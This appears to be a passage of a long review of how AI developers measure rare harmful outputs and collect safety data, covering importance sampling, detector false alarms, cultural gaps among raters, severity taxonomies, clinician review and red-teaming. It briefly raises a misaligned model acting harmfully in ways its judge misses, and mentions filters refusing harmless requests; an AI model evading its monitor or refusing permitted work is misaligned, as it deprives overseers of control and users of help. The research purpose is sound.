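| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look almost equally safe after one answer but differ after 10,000. A developer who saw only the first column would have no reason to prefer Phi-4 to Llama-3.1-8B.

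Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the modification. If $\pi(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the modified model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

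$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the modified one gives the same answer 20% of the time. A tester who collected 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones, but would see about 100 in 500 answers from the modified model. Each of these gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so together they add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's true rate.

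In the experiments, this method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out questions for which 10,000 direct samples had produced no harmful answer, since there was nothing to compare with. The method also yields estimates far below one in 10,000, including one of about five in a trillion, but 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm them.

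The correction works only if the modified model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the original can produce an unusual kind of harmful answer that the modified model almost never gives, the estimate will probably be too low. Testers also need access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use the method on most commercial models.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the probability for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from less than one in a million to 19% in its most harmful rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the risk from people who ask the same thing in their own words.

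Estimates for many wordings are more useful. The researchers used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they split the questions at random, so most of the 70% were probably rewordings of questions in the 30%. This made the test easier than predicting answers to questions on a new subject.

Eshra and colleagues adapt an engineering method for models that testers can access only through prompts. The method approaches a rare event in stages. The tester runs a batch of prompts, keeps those that gave the worst results (say, the worst tenth), generates variations on them and repeats the process. If each stage keeps one result in ten, a failure reached after four stages has a probability of about $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, as few as 200 prompts were enough for an estimate.

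This approach needs a severity scale that can rank answers even when none is bad enough to count as a failure. So far, Eshra and colleagues have tried it only on answers that were far too long or repetitive, which a computer can score by counting words. Scoring how close an answer comes to helping someone build a weapon would be much harder. Eshra and colleagues also used artificial prompts, and they warn against reading the probabilities as estimates of how often failures occur in real use.

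### Why detectors of rare harms mislead

Every method in this section that counts harmful answers needs something to recognise them, usually another language model. When the harm is rare, even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the same frequency that OpenAI estimates for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of the harmful conversations, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations:

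| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. A developer who treated every alarm as real would think the harm was about 100 times as common as it is.

In principle, the developer can correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change the result. The detector flags 1.0098% of all conversations, and 1% of harmless conversations trigger a false alarm. If the developer assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.99%, the corrected estimate would be twice the true frequency. If the developer assumed 1.01%, the estimate would fall slightly below zero.

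A second check on the flagged conversations helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, it would leave about 98 real cases and 100 false alarms. Running the same language model twice would help much less, because it would probably misclassify the same conversations both times. Human reviewers can read the flagged conversations instead, though they may also fail to recognise a technical harm.

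Missed cases are harder to find. In the example, the one harmful conversation that the detector misses is among the 989,902 it passed, so reviewers would be very unlikely to find it by reading a sample. They can measure sensitivity on harmful conversations written by experts, but a detector that catches those may still miss a real case that looks different. Angell and colleagues similarly worry that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave harmfully in ways that its judge doesn't detect.

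False alarms also limit how rare a harm repeated sampling can measure. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of questions would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, even from a perfectly safe model. False alarms probably don't explain most of the Llama models' results. The judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of questions from Olmo-3-7B, which implies that it wrongly flagged at most about one of that model's answers in 50,000, unless its errors were concentrated on a few questions. But even at one in 50,000, false alarms would far outnumber real cases of a harm that occurs once in a million answers.

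## How can the cultural gap be measured?

The simplest way to measure a cultural gap is to count the countries that raters come from, but this doesn't show whether the gap matters. A dataset with no raters from Peru loses nothing if Peruvians would have made the same choices as everyone else. A researcher also needs to know whether groups judge the same items differently, and how many verdicts would change if one group were absent. These measures can give different results. Two groups might differ slightly on every item without changing any majority verdict, or be equally strict on average and still reach opposite verdicts on hundreds of items.

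Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examine all three for datasets in which raters judge how safe or offensive single items are. The raters do not compare two responses, so applying the results to preference datasets is an inference, but a reasonable one, since a rater who finds a reply offensive will probably reject it.

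### Comparing the raters with a target population

This comparison requires a record of the raters' backgrounds, which few datasets provide. Saakyan and colleagues followed the citations of well-known safety datasets, searched major conferences for papers on culture and safety, and found 1,062 candidate records. Only eight were datasets that reported both where raters came from and demographics such as age and gender. The search probably also returned many papers without any ratings, so these counts don't measure the share of safety datasets that report this information. None of the eight had recruited raters to balance both culture and demographics, and in one, 97% of the raters came from a single group of culturally similar countries.

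The comparison also requires a target, which a developer could take from records of its own users or a survey of the general population. Agarwal and colleagues use the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. The choice of target can change the result a lot. For example, the US and UK make up about 5% of the world's population, so PRISM's tilt towards them looks extreme by that standard, but it would probably look less extreme compared with the world's chatbot users.

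Researchers must also decide which country to assign to someone born in Nigeria who now lives in London. In PRISM, country of birth predicted safety ratings slightly better than country of residence. In DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images, country of birth helped predict ratings but nationality did not. Saakyan and colleagues therefore recommend recording where raters were born or have lived longest.

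### Do groups judge the same items differently?

A simple comparison of average ratings can mislead. One group may look stricter because its raters are older, because it happens to include a few very strict people, or because it rated nastier items. Multilevel regression estimates these influences together. For rater $i$ and item $j$, the model is

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{culture}(i)} + \beta_{\text{demographics}(i)} + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

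Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline rating, and the next two terms are the shifts shared by people with the same cultural background and by people with the same demographics. The term $u_i$ is how much stricter or milder person $i$ is, $v_j$ is how harmful item $j$ is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. For yes-or-no judgements, a logistic version predicts the probability of "unsafe" instead.

Saakyan and colleagues measured culture by cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The Latin America zone, for example, includes the Philippines. In six of the eight datasets, adding a term for cultural zone to the model improved its fit by more than chance would explain.

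| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Reduction in rater variance from adding zone to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 6.5% |
| D3 | Offensiveness of text | 4,309 | 4.8% |
| Severity | How upsetting harmful topics are | 1,416 | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 2.1% (not significant) |
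| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | 1.1% |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1.1% |
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | 636 | None (not significant) |

Rater variance is the variance of $u_i$, which captures differences in strictness between raters that the model can't otherwise explain. Adding cultural zone reduced it by only 4.6% on average, with a median of 2.7%. CulturalFrames raises the average, but its raters judged only images made for their own culture, so the model can't fully separate stricter raters from worse images.

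### What does so small a share mean?

Culture is a poor guide to how strict any one rater will be. Suppose two cultural zones supply equal numbers of raters and account for 4.6% of the variance in strictness. If strictness follows a bell curve, a random rater from the stricter zone would be stricter than a random rater from the other about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if zones made no difference. Adding one or two people from a missing culture would therefore reveal little about that culture.

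Culture's share is small, but so is that of demographics, which developers consider more often. Compared with a model that included neither, demographics reduced rater variance by about 5.3% on average and cultural zone by about 5.1%.

The figure also misses disagreements that vary from item to item, because the regression gives each zone a single shift that applies to every item. If people in one zone are harsher on insults to religion and milder on insults about sexuality, the two differences can cancel out, and the zone will look average. Researchers have to examine individual items to find such disagreements.

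### How many verdicts depend on one group?

Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one cultural quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. Without that quadrant's raters, the dataset would record the item as safe. They use quadrants here instead of zones because each item has too few raters per zone. A quadrant counts only if it has at least three raters for the item and they are not all of the same gender, age group or, where the data allow, ethnicity.

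In one D3 item, a commenter calls something disgusting and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant found the comment offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did.

With so few raters, the raw shares of 0% and 100% are unreliable. The method therefore starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of objectors in a quadrant as equally likely, and updates it with the votes. If $k$ of $n$ raters say "unsafe", the result is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. The part of it above one half is $H$, the probability that a majority of the quadrant would call the item unsafe:

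- For 0 of 8 raters, $H = 0.5^9 \approx 0.002$.
- For 5 of 5 raters, $H = 1 - 0.5^6 \approx 0.984$.

The sensitivity score for quadrant $q$ is the probability that its majority would object and the majority of every other quadrant would not:

$$S_q = H_q \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - H_{q'})$$

The votes from these two quadrants give a score of 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98. An item counts as culturally sensitive if its score exceeds 0.5.

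A pooled majority vote would label this comment safe because only 5 of the 13 raters objected. Even if all four quadrants supplied equal numbers of raters, a comment that everyone in just one quadrant objected to would get only 25% unsafe votes and still be labeled safe. A developer therefore has to count each group's votes separately as well as recruit the missing raters.

The group whose absence matters can also be a secular one. A CREHate post congratulates Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". In the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 of 15 raters judged it hateful, compared with 1 of 5 in the secular, survival quadrant. Across the six datasets in which several quadrants had judged the same items, 915 items were culturally sensitive. The traditional, survival quadrant was the only one to object to 484 of them, and the secular, self-expression quadrant was the only one to object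 to 209.

### How reliable is the 10% estimate?

Roughly 10% of items were culturally sensitive at the standard threshold of 0.5, but the rate fell sharply as the threshold rose.

| Dataset | Usable items | Score above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 13.1% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| NLPositionality | 9 | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
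| D3 | 4,453 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Severity | 66 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Average of the datasets | | 10.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Splits as clear as the one over the Catholic Church are rare. Only about three of D3's 4,453 usable items scored above 0.95.

Some of the items near the lower threshold are probably there by chance. Suppose two quadrants have eight raters each. The score exceeds 0.5 whenever at least five raters in one quadrant and at most three in the other call the item unsafe. If the quadrants didn't differ and every rater had a 40% chance of calling the item unsafe, the score would exceed 0.5 about 21% of the time and 0.7 about 6% of the time. Items that divide raters this much are only part of any dataset, so the true number of false positives is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by shuffling the raters among quadrants at random and counting again.

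But a strict threshold also discards real disagreements. If each of the four quadrants had only three raters, an item that everyone in one quadrant objected to and no one else did would score only 0.77. The definition also leaves out every item that two quadrants object to. Saakyan and colleagues call their result a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

They conclude that about 10% of unsafe items are missed, but the percentages are shares of all usable items, including safe ones. The share of unsafe items missed could be much greater. DICES-990 compares raters in the US and India. Based on the paper's counts for its classifier experiments, a majority of the Indian raters' quadrant would probably have called 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe. For 107 of these (48%), no other quadrant objected.

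A developer can't decide how to handle these items from a high rate alone. Treating the comment about the Catholic Church as unsafe everywhere would stop a chatbot from repeating a fairly ordinary criticism of a powerful institution. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to excessive refusals or censorship, and they suggest adapting a model to the places where people use it.

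### Can language models stand in for the missing raters?

If a language model could predict how people in each quadrant would vote, a developer wouldn't need to recruit them. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using 7,119 items from D3, CREHate and DICES-990. They fine-tuned two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on human ratings, and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to judge as a rater from each quadrant would.

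The models' F1 scores can run from 0 to 1, and a score is high only if the model finds most of the unsafe items and raises few false alarms. If half the items are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.67. The models beat that program on CREHate and DICES-990 but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants. On D3, every model did about as well as the program or worse for the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant. Those two quadrants are the least represented across the eight datasets, so developers would most need the models as substitutes there. All four models were small or inexpensive, and a leading model might do better.

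Finding items that should have a wider range of raters is easier. On equal numbers of culturally sensitive items and items that every quadrant considered safe, Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Only Gemma's improvement over the 0.67 baseline was statistically significant.

Even a modest classifier could save money by reducing the number of items that a diverse group of raters has to read. Suppose it correctly classifies 72% of both sensitive and other items, and 109 of every 1,000 items are sensitive, as in D3. It would send the raters about 328 of every 1,000 items, including 78 of the 109 sensitive ones. But a developer couldn't simply reuse the classifier elsewhere, because training on D3 did not carry over to sensitive items in the other two datasets. An ordinary safety filter wouldn't work either, because models trained to separate plainly safe from plainly unsafe items could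 not identify the sensitive ones.

### Comparing models with survey answers

Researchers can check whether a skewed rater pool has affected a model by giving the model questions from an international survey and comparing its answers with each country's. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) provides a widely used set of 2,556 such questions, GlobalOpinionQA, from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes.

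A reward model can't answer a question, but it can score each possible answer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) converts the scores into shares:

$$P(\text{answer } k) = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_m e^{r_m}}$$

If three answers to a question have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a softmax converts these to shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. A researcher can then measure how far these shares are from the shares of people in a country who actually chose each answer, say 30%, 30% and 40%.

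How favorably a model rates a country is separate from how well it predicts the preferences of people there. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) used a reward model to score 181 countries as answers to questions such as which country is best or worst. A model could rate Brazil highly on such a test and still predict Brazilians' preferences badly.

The most direct test uses people's own choices between responses. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested an open reward model on PRISM choices from seven countries. Its accuracy ranged from 52% for Mexico, barely better than guessing, to 64% for South Africa. A better sign of a cultural gap than low accuracy is how much accuracy improves when the model trains on the country's own comparisons, because some groups' choices may just be noisier. After this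 training, accuracy on held-out raters rose to 61% for Mexico but fell to 62% for South Africa. The original model was evidently missing something that the Mexican raters had in common. But PRISM has few raters in each of these countries and the test used only 15% of them, so the figures are uncertain.

### Do the results survive a change of wording?

Survey comparisons are cheap and cover many countries, but a model's answers can depend on how the researcher asks. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries' answers was 0.114. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

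Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o favoured some countries when they made it choose between lives in different countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

People's survey answers also change with the framing and order of questions, as *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges, so a model's answers needn't be perfectly stable. But if a trivial change to the prompt shifts a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, a researcher can't say which country the model resembles. A model may also seem close to a country just because both score near the middle of the scales. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were all near the middle of almost every scale.

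In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models the ten questions commonly used to place a country on the Inglehart-Welzel map. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, random sampling and rewording caused more variation than there was between models. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, although another model barely moved. Yet all ten models that they could place on the map were on its self-expression side, including three from a Chinese company.

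The test behind the 49 cases uses differences between models as its point of comparison. If all the models had the same Western leaning, those differences would be small, and even a fairly precise survey would fail the test. The 49 cases therefore don't show that the survey fails to distinguish models from countries.

Refusals also make the gap harder to measure. One Llama model did not answer questions about homosexuality or abortion however they were worded, and a model built for Arabic speakers did not answer one about national pride. Researchers can't simply drop these questions, because they reveal some of the largest differences between cultures.

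Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) partly defend such tests in *GYROval*. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable choices that reflect opposite values. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature shifted some scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' order stayed broadly the same. A test like this can therefore show that one model is more secular than another, but not which country either model resembles, because no people have taken the test.

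Even the stable order may partly reflect a tendency to pick the second option. The options always appeared in the same order, and the one that raised a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically. A pilot study found no substantial effect of option order, but its details have been lost.

Concrete scenarios seem more reliable than direct questions about values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% on average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. Didenko and colleagues also cite correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between the values researchers infer from a model and the model's ratings of matching actions. Survey results can therefore support the broad claim that most models lean towards self-expression values, for example, but not a precise claim about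 whose preferences a chatbot will satisfy.

### Is a country a culture?

Most of these measurements assign people to a culture by country, and anthropologists have a serious objection to this. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues that colonisation, migration and politics shaped today's nation states, so their borders don't enclose uniform cultures. For example, a Tamil Christian and a Punjabi Sikh would both count as Indian, and a family that had moved from Punjab to Canada might count as Canadian. Grouping people by quadrant is even cruder, since it can put the Confucian and Orthodox European zones together.

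Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may oversimplify culture, stigmatise developing countries and encourage stereotypes about individuals. They defend using country as a proxy for culture as a "necessary pragmatic starting point", because existing datasets record little else about raters' cultures. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) similarly treats such proxies as showing only part of a culture.

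People's answers to questions about values can also indicate which country they come from. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 500 people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey. It identified which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is compatible with the small effect of cultural zone on strictness, because slight differences on dozens of questions can together distinguish one country from another. But the five countries were India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and neighbouring countries would probably be harder to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues' survey also suggested that country may matter less for everyday chatbot requests.

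Better data could settle much of this disagreement. If datasets recorded raters' regions, religions and answers to a few questions about values, researchers could add these to the same regression and see whether they explain more of the variation between raters than country does. Raters would lose some privacy, though, because each extra detail makes them easier to identify.

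## Which collection methods bring in rare severe harms?

Developers can write dangerous prompts, have models produce harmful answers, and pay specialists to judge the results. These methods find harms that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but somebody has to think of the harm first. Developers can also change the training objective to give the worst outcomes more weight, but this helps only if the data already contains examples of them. Written rules can cover a harm nobody has seen, if the model applying them recognises it.

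| Method | What it changes | Main gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Graded taxonomies | Prompts and the form of judgement | Harms outside the categories |
| Expert collection | Raters, and usually prompts | Subjects with few experts, or on which they disagree |
| Directed red-teaming | Prompts | Attacks that nobody tries |
| Deliberately varied candidates | Candidate responses | Prompts that nobody collected |
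| Tail-risk objectives | Only how training weights the data | Harms missing from the data |
| Written rules and AI feedback | Raters and the form of judgement | Cases that the AI judge misreads |

### Grading harms by type and severity

For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues sorted harms into 19 categories, such as cybercrime and endangering public health, and gave each one up to three severity levels:

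- **Minor:** slight discomfort or a limited effect on society, which people can deal with themselves.
- **Moderate:** noticeable damage, possibly including someone's death, which requires help from the government or professionals.
- **Severe:** damage to whole groups, such as mass casualties, which requires a national or international response.

Researchers wrote 30 example prompts for each category and gave them to language models, along with definitions of the severity levels and safety guidelines for the new prompts to violate. The models wrote prompts in sets of three, ranging from minor to severe. Models wrote 77.6% of the dataset's 44,600 prompts. This method can produce any number of severe prompts without waiting for real users to send them.

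Ji and colleagues also varied the candidate responses. For each prompt, they generated one answer and ten alternatives, then paired the first answer with one of the three alternatives least similar to it. The models they used had been trained to follow instructions but were not finished chatbots, which probably made harmful answers more common.

Raters labelled each answer's harm categories and severity before they compared pairs. For much of the data, they made one choice about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. In one pair, the rater labelled both answers to a request for help with stealing classified data as severe, but found one more helpful and the other less harmful, a difference that a single overall choice would not have recorded.

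### How severity enters training

Ji and colleagues used the severity levels mainly to train a moderation classifier, a filter that checks conversations. It separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy but identified only 64% of the severe cases as severe. It may have flagged many of the others as less severe, so a filter that blocked everything unsafe would probably catch more than 64%. The classifier also flagged nearly 8% of safe answers as unsafe. That rate would probably be lower in ordinary conversations, since most of the test answers responded to dangerous questions, but a chatbot using this filter would still refuse some harmless requests.

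To train language models, they used a method called Safe RLHF. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness choices and a separate cost model on the harmlessness choices, then trains the language model to earn high rewards while keeping its average cost below a limit. The cost model also learns whether each answer is harmful at all. If $C$ is the cost that it gives an answer, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, this part of its loss is

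$$-\log \sigma(s \cdot C)$$

A harmful answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13, so training pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero. But the formula doesn't include the severity levels, and $s$ is +1 whether the answer leaks a friend's phone number or could help someone start a pandemic. Raters' harmlessness choices can carry some information about severity, but both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the training data seldom pairs a minor harm with a severe one. Even so, Ji and colleagues report that the cost model's scores matched people's safety grades well, which suggests that it learned something about severity.

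The trained models did improve. The table shows how often evaluators judged each trained model more harmless than its original version.

| Training data | Alpaca1 | Alpaca2 | Alpaca3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, separate choices | 83.7% | 63.8% | 77.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, one overall choice | 86.1% | 88.6% | 86.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, separate choices | 86.5% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

Separate choices also improved helpfulness. However, the models in the last two rows differ in training method as well as data, and Ji and colleagues didn't compare training with and without severity labels. The results are therefore better evidence for separating helpfulness from harmlessness than for grading severity.

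Other researchers have trained a reward model directly to rank responses by severity (*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, 2026). It ranked them much more accurately than the alternatives did, mainly because of the extra severity examples. But most of the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so the result doesn't show that the model could rank an unfamiliar harm. Safety data also usually has simpler labels. *BSO* (2026), which proposes a newer safety-training method, still assumes that each response is labeled only as safe or unsafe.

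PKU-SafeRLHF probably remains weakest on technical harms. The instructions for raters listed questions that required expert knowledge of coding, finance, computer science or physics as impossible to mark, so answers that only a specialist could recognise as dangerous were among the most likely to be left out. Publishing the dataset is also risky, because the harmful answers that help train a cost model to detect danger could also be used to train a malicious assistant. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this risk and condemn such use.

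### Specialists as raters: OpenAI's mental-health work

Specialists can judge cases that lay raters would get wrong. The fullest public account of using specialists this way is OpenAI's 2025 work on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The company first identified the types of harm that could arise, then estimated how common such conversations were. It also wrote and refined detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each problem and what good and bad responses look like. Outside clinicians reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI used the taxonomies to teach the model and to measure its behaviour.

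The company drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped by writing ideal responses, rating responses from different models, analysing responses or advising on the approach. This changed both the raters and the kind of feedback they gave, because an ideal response shows what a model should do even when every existing candidate is bad.

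OpenAI also changed the prompts by selecting conversations likely to make a model fail. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, including 677 about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies. A random sample of 1,800 messages would probably contain none with signs of psychosis or mania, since the expected number is 0.18.

| Area | Share of messages | Clinicians' reviews: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Automated tests: acceptable responses before and after the update | ChatGPT traffic: fewer unacceptable responses |
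|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.01% | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 42% | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI evaluated its own work, and each measure has a weakness:

- **Clinicians' reviews.** They compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, so some of the improvement may predate the mental-health update. The percentages also don't show how many bad responses remained. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 80% to 49%, or from 10% to 6%.
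- **Automated tests.** These did compare the new GPT-5 with the version it replaced. But OpenAI graded the model against the same taxonomies that it had used to teach it, so a high score could partly reflect how well the model had learned OpenAI's preferred wording.
- **ChatGPT traffic.** OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, so better training may explain only part of the reduction.

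The case therefore shows that a company can collect hundreds of expert judgements on a very rare problem, and it is fairly good evidence that doing so helps. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it turned their ratings into comparisons for a reward model.

### What if the specialists disagree?

OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. They would have agreed 50% of the time by chance if half the responses had been undesirable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility that experts disagree because they have fundamentally different views of a good response, rather than because they make mistakes. For example, one psychiatrist might want a chatbot to challenge a delusion immediately, while another might want it to calm the user first.

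If so, averaging their ratings could reward a compromise that neither would recommend. Stanford University (2026) reported on researchers who want developers to use expert disagreement in training. A developer could keep each clinician's rating, train the model firmly against responses that nearly all of them reject, and allow several kinds of response where they disagree. This should work fairly well for the most severe failures if clinicians agree more about those than about tone, but OpenAI's overall figures don't show whether they do.

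Expert time is also scarce. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), only 12 of the 21 clinicians who agreed to take part finished the experiment. The paper suggests showing clinicians general patterns of failure instead of having them test every system repeatedly.

Finding enough specialists would probably be harder for catastrophic harms. Fewer people can judge whether an answer would help someone build a biological weapon, and a company can't safely send such answers to a large network of reviewers. This is an inference from the mental-health case, where clinicians also had the advantage of seeing patients with these problems in their ordinary work.

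### Did the improvements last?

Later tests of OpenAI's models give mixed results. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures how often chatbots show behaviours linked to delusions, found lower rates of delusional behaviours in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4o. The most common one still had a rate of 41% in GPT-5.4, compared with 81% in GPT-4o.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) found a less encouraging pattern when it tested successive versions of GPT-5.

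| Subject of the test | GPT-5: harmful responses | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% |

The study compared these models with Ash, a mental-health app, which did best on all three subjects. The study's definition of harm may also differ from OpenAI's, and it doesn't show what caused the increase after GPT-5. But the results are a good reason to repeat expert tests for every new model, since an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next.

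Safer responses can be unkind. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a user with burnout took Claude Haiku 4.5's concern as a sign of real empathy. The model kept correcting the user and warned that believing an AI is becoming conscious is a known risk. This avoided encouraging the delusion, but similar responses made the model more dismissive than GPT-5.5 across the study. A distressed user who feels dismissed may leave. Raters should judge warmth as well as safety, or training could make models less likely to encourage delusions but more dismissive of distressed users.

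### Searching for failures on purpose

Directed red-teaming asks people to look for a particular failure rather than any harm they can think of. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* describes a two-stage study of this kind. Researchers first identified recurring problems in AI responses to real patients' questions. They then wrote 120 adversarial questions to trigger those problems and had a separate group of experts review the responses. The first stage makes the search more realistic, and the second produces many examples of a failure that might otherwise appear only once or twice. Forecasts of which queries are closest to causing a failure could also help developers decide where to search.

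Developers can also look for failures among the candidate responses. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that sampling more varied responses reveals more of the rare failures and provides better material for safety training.

If a well-trained model almost never writes a harmful answer, a developer can get one from a model without safety training and pair it with a safe answer. But if all the harmful answers come from one model and all the safe ones from another, a reward model could learn to recognise each model's writing style instead of the harm. Having each model write some harmful and some safe answers would reduce this risk.

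Deliberate searches also expose raters to more disturbing material. Suppose a rater makes 100 comparisons a day and a harm arises once in 10,000 conversations. In a random sample, the rater would see it about once every 100 working days. If the developer makes it 10% of the data, the rater would see it about ten times a day. Shorter shifts, counselling and the right to skip a case could reduce distress, but would make collection slower and more expensive.

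### Oversampling and reweighting

Oversampling means collecting more examples of a rare harm than would occur naturally. For example, if a harm arises once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 100,000 comparisons would contain about ten examples of it, but a developer could choose to make 10,000 of those comparisons about that harm.

The enlarged share makes the dataset misleading as a picture of ordinary use. To correct for this, the developer can give each example a weight

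$$w = \frac{p}{q}$$

where $p$ is the share of real conversations that belong to its type and $q$ is that type's share of the dataset. The rare cases get a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, and the ordinary ones get 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11.

If the model fails on 20% of the rare cases and 1% of the ordinary ones, its failure rate on the dataset is 2.9%. After reweighting, the estimated failure rate in real use is 1.0%. The 10,000 rare examples now have the same total weight as ten ordinary conversations in a random sample. But having 10,000 rare examples instead of ten reduces the standard error of the 20% estimate from about 13 percentage points to 0.4.

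The same weights would be a mistake in training, because they would give the rare harm almost as little influence as it had in a random sample. If the developer leaves the data unweighted, each rare case counts about 1,100 times as much as it would with the weights. Oversampling therefore involves a judgement about severity, even if nobody states it. A developer could make that judgement explicit by multiplying each weight by an estimate of how bad the harm is.

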